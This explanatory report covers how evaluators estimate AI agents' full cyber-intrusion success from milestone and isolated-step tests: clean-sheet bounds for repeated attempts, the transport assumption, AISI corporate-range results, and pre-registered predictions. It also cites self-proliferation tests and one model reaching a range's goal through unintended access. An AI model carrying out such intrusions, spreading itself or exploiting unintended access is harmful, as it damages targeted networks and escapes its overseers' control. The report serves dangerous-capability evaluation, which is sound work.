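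Testing milestones separately gives more precise estimates when the method's assumptions hold. Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent has a 1-in-20 chance of passing each, so it completes the task about once in 400 runs. In 100 full runs, about 95 fail at the first milestone and provide no data on the second. Testing each milestone 100 times takes about the same resources and, in the researchers' simulation, gives an estimate with 9.5 times less variance. Repeated estimates therefore agree much more closely, but they can still all be too high or all be too low.

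### Repeated attempts and the clean sheet

A low success rate per attempt may still be dangerous if an attacker can try many times. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, an October 2026 preprint, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues calculate how much protection a record of failures gives against such an attacker. They call a record with no successes at any milestone a clean sheet. They count each try at a milestone as one attempt, so a complete run uses several.

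The probability of full compromise depends on how much progress the attacker loses after a failure. Suppose an attack has k milestones, each attempt at a milestone succeeds with a small probability p, and the attacker can make B attempts. If every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, full compromise requires k consecutive successes. Such a run could end at roughly B different attempts, with probability pᵏ at each, so the probability of full compromise is about Bpᵏ.

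If the attacker keeps all progress, the k successes can fall on any of the B attempts. There are about Bᵏ/k! ways to choose them, so the risk is about (Bp)ᵏ/k!. This approximation requires Bp to be small, while the formula for lost progress requires only Bpᵏ to be small. If a checkpoint saves part of the progress, the risk is between the two. The table uses four milestones, a 0.1% success rate per attempt and 100 attempts.

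| After a failure | Approximate risk | In this example | Effect of doubling the attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All progress is lost | Bp⁴ | 1 in 10 billion | Risk doubles |
| Progress up to milestone 2 is safe | B²p⁴/2 | 1 in 200 million | Risk is 4 times higher |
| All progress is kept | B⁴p⁴/24 | 1 in 240,000 | Risk is 16 times higher |

Intrusions are often closer to the last row. A stolen password keeps working after a later step fails, and an attacker who controls one machine can try several ways of reaching the next. A defender who removes the attacker and changes every password moves the attack towards the first row.

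The preprint applies this reasoning to real results from Phuong and colleagues, who tested whether Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra could implement a research paper. The task was part of an assessment of self-proliferation, an agent's ability to sustain and spread itself. Each model failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask how many attempts an agent could make before its risk of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

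An agent that fails all forty runs could still have an 8.8% chance of success at every milestone, since such an agent would fail all forty 2.5% of the time (0.912⁴⁰). If each failure erases all progress, the agent needs four consecutive successes, which have a probability of 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. In 169 attempts, a sequence of four successes could end at 166 different points, so the chance of at least one such sequence is at most 166 in 16,600, or 1%. The forty failures therefore support the 1% limit for up to 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted calculation extends this to 185.

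If the agent keeps its progress, the same record supports only 10 attempts, four of which must succeed for the agent to finish. By the eleventh attempt, an agent with an 8.8% success rate has more than a 1% chance of finishing.

The guarantee quickly becomes impractical to extend to a persistent attacker. For a campaign of one million attempts and a risk limit of 1 in 10,000, the preprint's best certificates require about 1,200 failed test attempts if progress is lost between attempts and 16 million if it is kept. The method also certifies nothing if the agent succeeds even once during the tests. Current frontier models pass many steps of an ordinary range, so the method is mainly relevant to weaker models or unusually hard steps.

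### The transport assumption

These limits apply to a real attack only if the transport assumption holds. In the preprint's strict form, this means that the agent's chance of reaching each milestone is never higher in a real attack than in the test, after every possible history, including whatever the agent has learned from earlier attempts. The calculation also excludes skipped milestones and alternative routes. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues emphasise that the tests do not check the transport assumption.

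The estimate for a full run depends heavily on whether milestones succeed independently. Suppose one hidden factor, such as whether the scaffold starts with a working connection, decides every milestone in a run and is favourable 8.8% of the time. Tests from prepared states would produce forty failures exactly as often as before, but a full run would succeed 8.8% of the time rather than once in 16,600 runs.

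Preparing a state can also change the agent's chances directly. In the script-modification task from 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo completed one of 100 full runs under strict grading. When the researchers started the second milestone from the model's own successful attempts at the first, which were few and poor, they estimated a full-run success rate of 0.1%. Starting from a human-written solution instead raised the estimate by a factor of about 40, to 4.3%. One success in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, so the higher estimate may not be wrong.

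A clean, expert-prepared state often makes the next step easier, in which case the isolated score is a valid upper limit. But it can also lack information that the agent would have gathered on the way, which may be why Yu and colleagues' agents exploited a larger share of targets when they had found the vulnerability themselves.

An evaluator can test part of the assumption by saving the range and the agent's conversation whenever the agent reaches a milestone by itself. The evaluator then restarts the agent from these saved states and, separately, from the expert's state, and compares the success rates. If the agent's rate is clearly higher from its own states, the isolated score is not an upper limit.

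Even if an agent's average success rate on the next step is the same from its own states as from the expert's, its chance of completing the attack may differ, because averages can hide differences between runs. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance at each of two remaining steps from the expert's state. Half of its own states are good and give it a 90% chance at each step, while the other half are poor and give it 10%. Its average for the next step is again 50%, but it completes both steps 41% of the time from its own states, compared with 25% from the expert's. The evaluator should therefore restart from the saved states and run the rest of the attack, instead of testing only the next step.

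### Average steps and full completions

AISI's 32-step corporate range, The Last Ones, can be used to compare partial progress with complete takeover. The table combines AISI's April and May 2026 results with the first GPT-5.5 test, as reported in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

| Model | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
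| GPT-5.5, first test | About 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, May report | – | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May | – | 6 of 10 |

An average step count alone cannot show where a typical run stopped or how close a model is to finishing. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in April, but its three complete runs contributed 96 steps, so the seven unfinished ones averaged about 18. Opus 4.6's average of 16 could come from runs that all stopped halfway or from a mixture of early and late failures.

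Using such an average in the product rule also gives far too low an estimate, because the average counts steps that the agent never reached as failures. Mythos Preview completed 69% of the steps, and 0.69³² would predict about one takeover in 160,000 runs. If the steps are sequential and each unfinished run ended at one failed step, the model passed 220 of the 227 steps it attempted, or 97%. Raising that rate to the 32nd power gives 37%, close to the 30% that AISI observed.

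The same calculation gives 32% for GPT-5.5's first test and 14% for Opus 4.6, but the observed rates were 20% and 0%. All three estimates are too high, perhaps because the later steps are harder, but ten runs are too few to be sure. The calculation is also easier than a real prediction because the step rate comes from the same runs as the completions.

The same models score higher on isolated tasks. AISI's six longest isolated tasks would each take a human expert at least eight hours. In the May report, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. But Mythos Preview completed the 20-hour range in 60% of attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 30%. A smaller token budget does not explain their lower success on the range, because they had up to 100 million tokens there, compared with 2.5 million on each isolated task.

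No published study seems to compare isolated scores with full-range results across many models under matched conditions. The closest available comparison uses scores on AISI's expert-level isolated tasks, reported in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

| Model | Expert-level isolated tasks | Full completions of The Last Ones at that time |
|---|---|---|
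| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | None reported |

The two models with the best isolated scores were the only two that had finished the range, so the isolated tasks may help identify which models to test on a full range. Four models are far too few for estimating a completion rate from an isolated score. The top two ranked in the opposite order on the range, but they differed by only one run in ten, which means very little.

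### Checking a prediction against new runs

The only convincing way to test a prediction is to write it down before the end-to-end runs and then compare it with the result. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded in all 12 attempts. The unintended access may explain part of the error, but the forecast still shows that even a range's builders can misjudge how long it will remain unsolved.

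*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) provides a precedent for a more systematic check. It describes a method that inferred the abilities of artificial agents from their results and then predicted their success on unseen tasks. Some agents simply went to the place where a reward was last visible, and the method misclassified this as an understanding that hidden objects still exist. Intrusion evaluators should expect a similar failure, because an agent could pass an isolated step by recalling a published attack and then fail on a range where that attack does not work.

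To test the product rule for intrusions, the evaluator first measures the isolated steps on one set of ranges and uses the results to choose a formula. The formula must specify how it handles retries, alternative routes and lost progress. The evaluator then measures the steps on a second set of ranges and, before starting any full runs, records a predicted completion rate and margin of error for each model. Comparing the accuracy of these predictions with that of a simple baseline, such as the previous model's completion rate, shows whether the step scores improve the prediction.

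The isolated and full runs need the same model checkpoint, scaffold, tools and safeguard settings. Matching the model's name is not enough, because a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed twice as many attempts as the earlier one. Budgets need particular care, as the different step limits in Cybench showed. If each of five isolated steps allows 2.5 million tokens, the full run should allow 12.5 million. Even then, an agent in the full run can use fewer tokens on an easy step and more on a hard one, which it can't do in the isolated tests. The evaluator can limit the tokens for each step in both tests or measure how much this flexibility helps.

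Suppose the step scores predict that the model will complete 33% of full runs, and it completes 6 of 10. The 95% interval runs from about 26% to 88%, so the prediction could still be right. If the model completes 30 of 50, the interval narrows to about 45% to 74%, and the evaluator can reject the prediction. The milestone records from those runs may show why the prediction was wrong, for example because the agent often skipped a step.

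The report should give the difference between the predicted and observed rates for every model and range. The signed average of these differences shows whether the method tends to predict rates that are too high or too low. In the 2024 study, the signed average was minus 14 percentage points for milestones and minus 55 for expert best-of-N. The average absolute error should appear beside it, because errors of plus 30 and minus 30 cancel out in a signed average.

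The 2023 study used the Brier score, which measures the quality of probability predictions. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. If a model succeeds in 30 of 50 runs, a prediction of 33% scores 0.31. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25, so in this case predicting from the step scores would have been worse than guessing with no information.

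New models and new ranges both require fresh checks. Correct help raised the score of one Gemini Flash model and lowered that of its successor, so a correction based on older models may make predictions for newer ones worse. Mathur reports that AISI plans to test models from both outside and inside the network in the next version of Zero Energy. AISI could then multiply the rate at which models get inside by their success rate from the prepared inside position, and compare the product with their full success rate from outside. A clear difference would show that multiplying isolated scores does not give the full success rate, even for an attack with only two parts.
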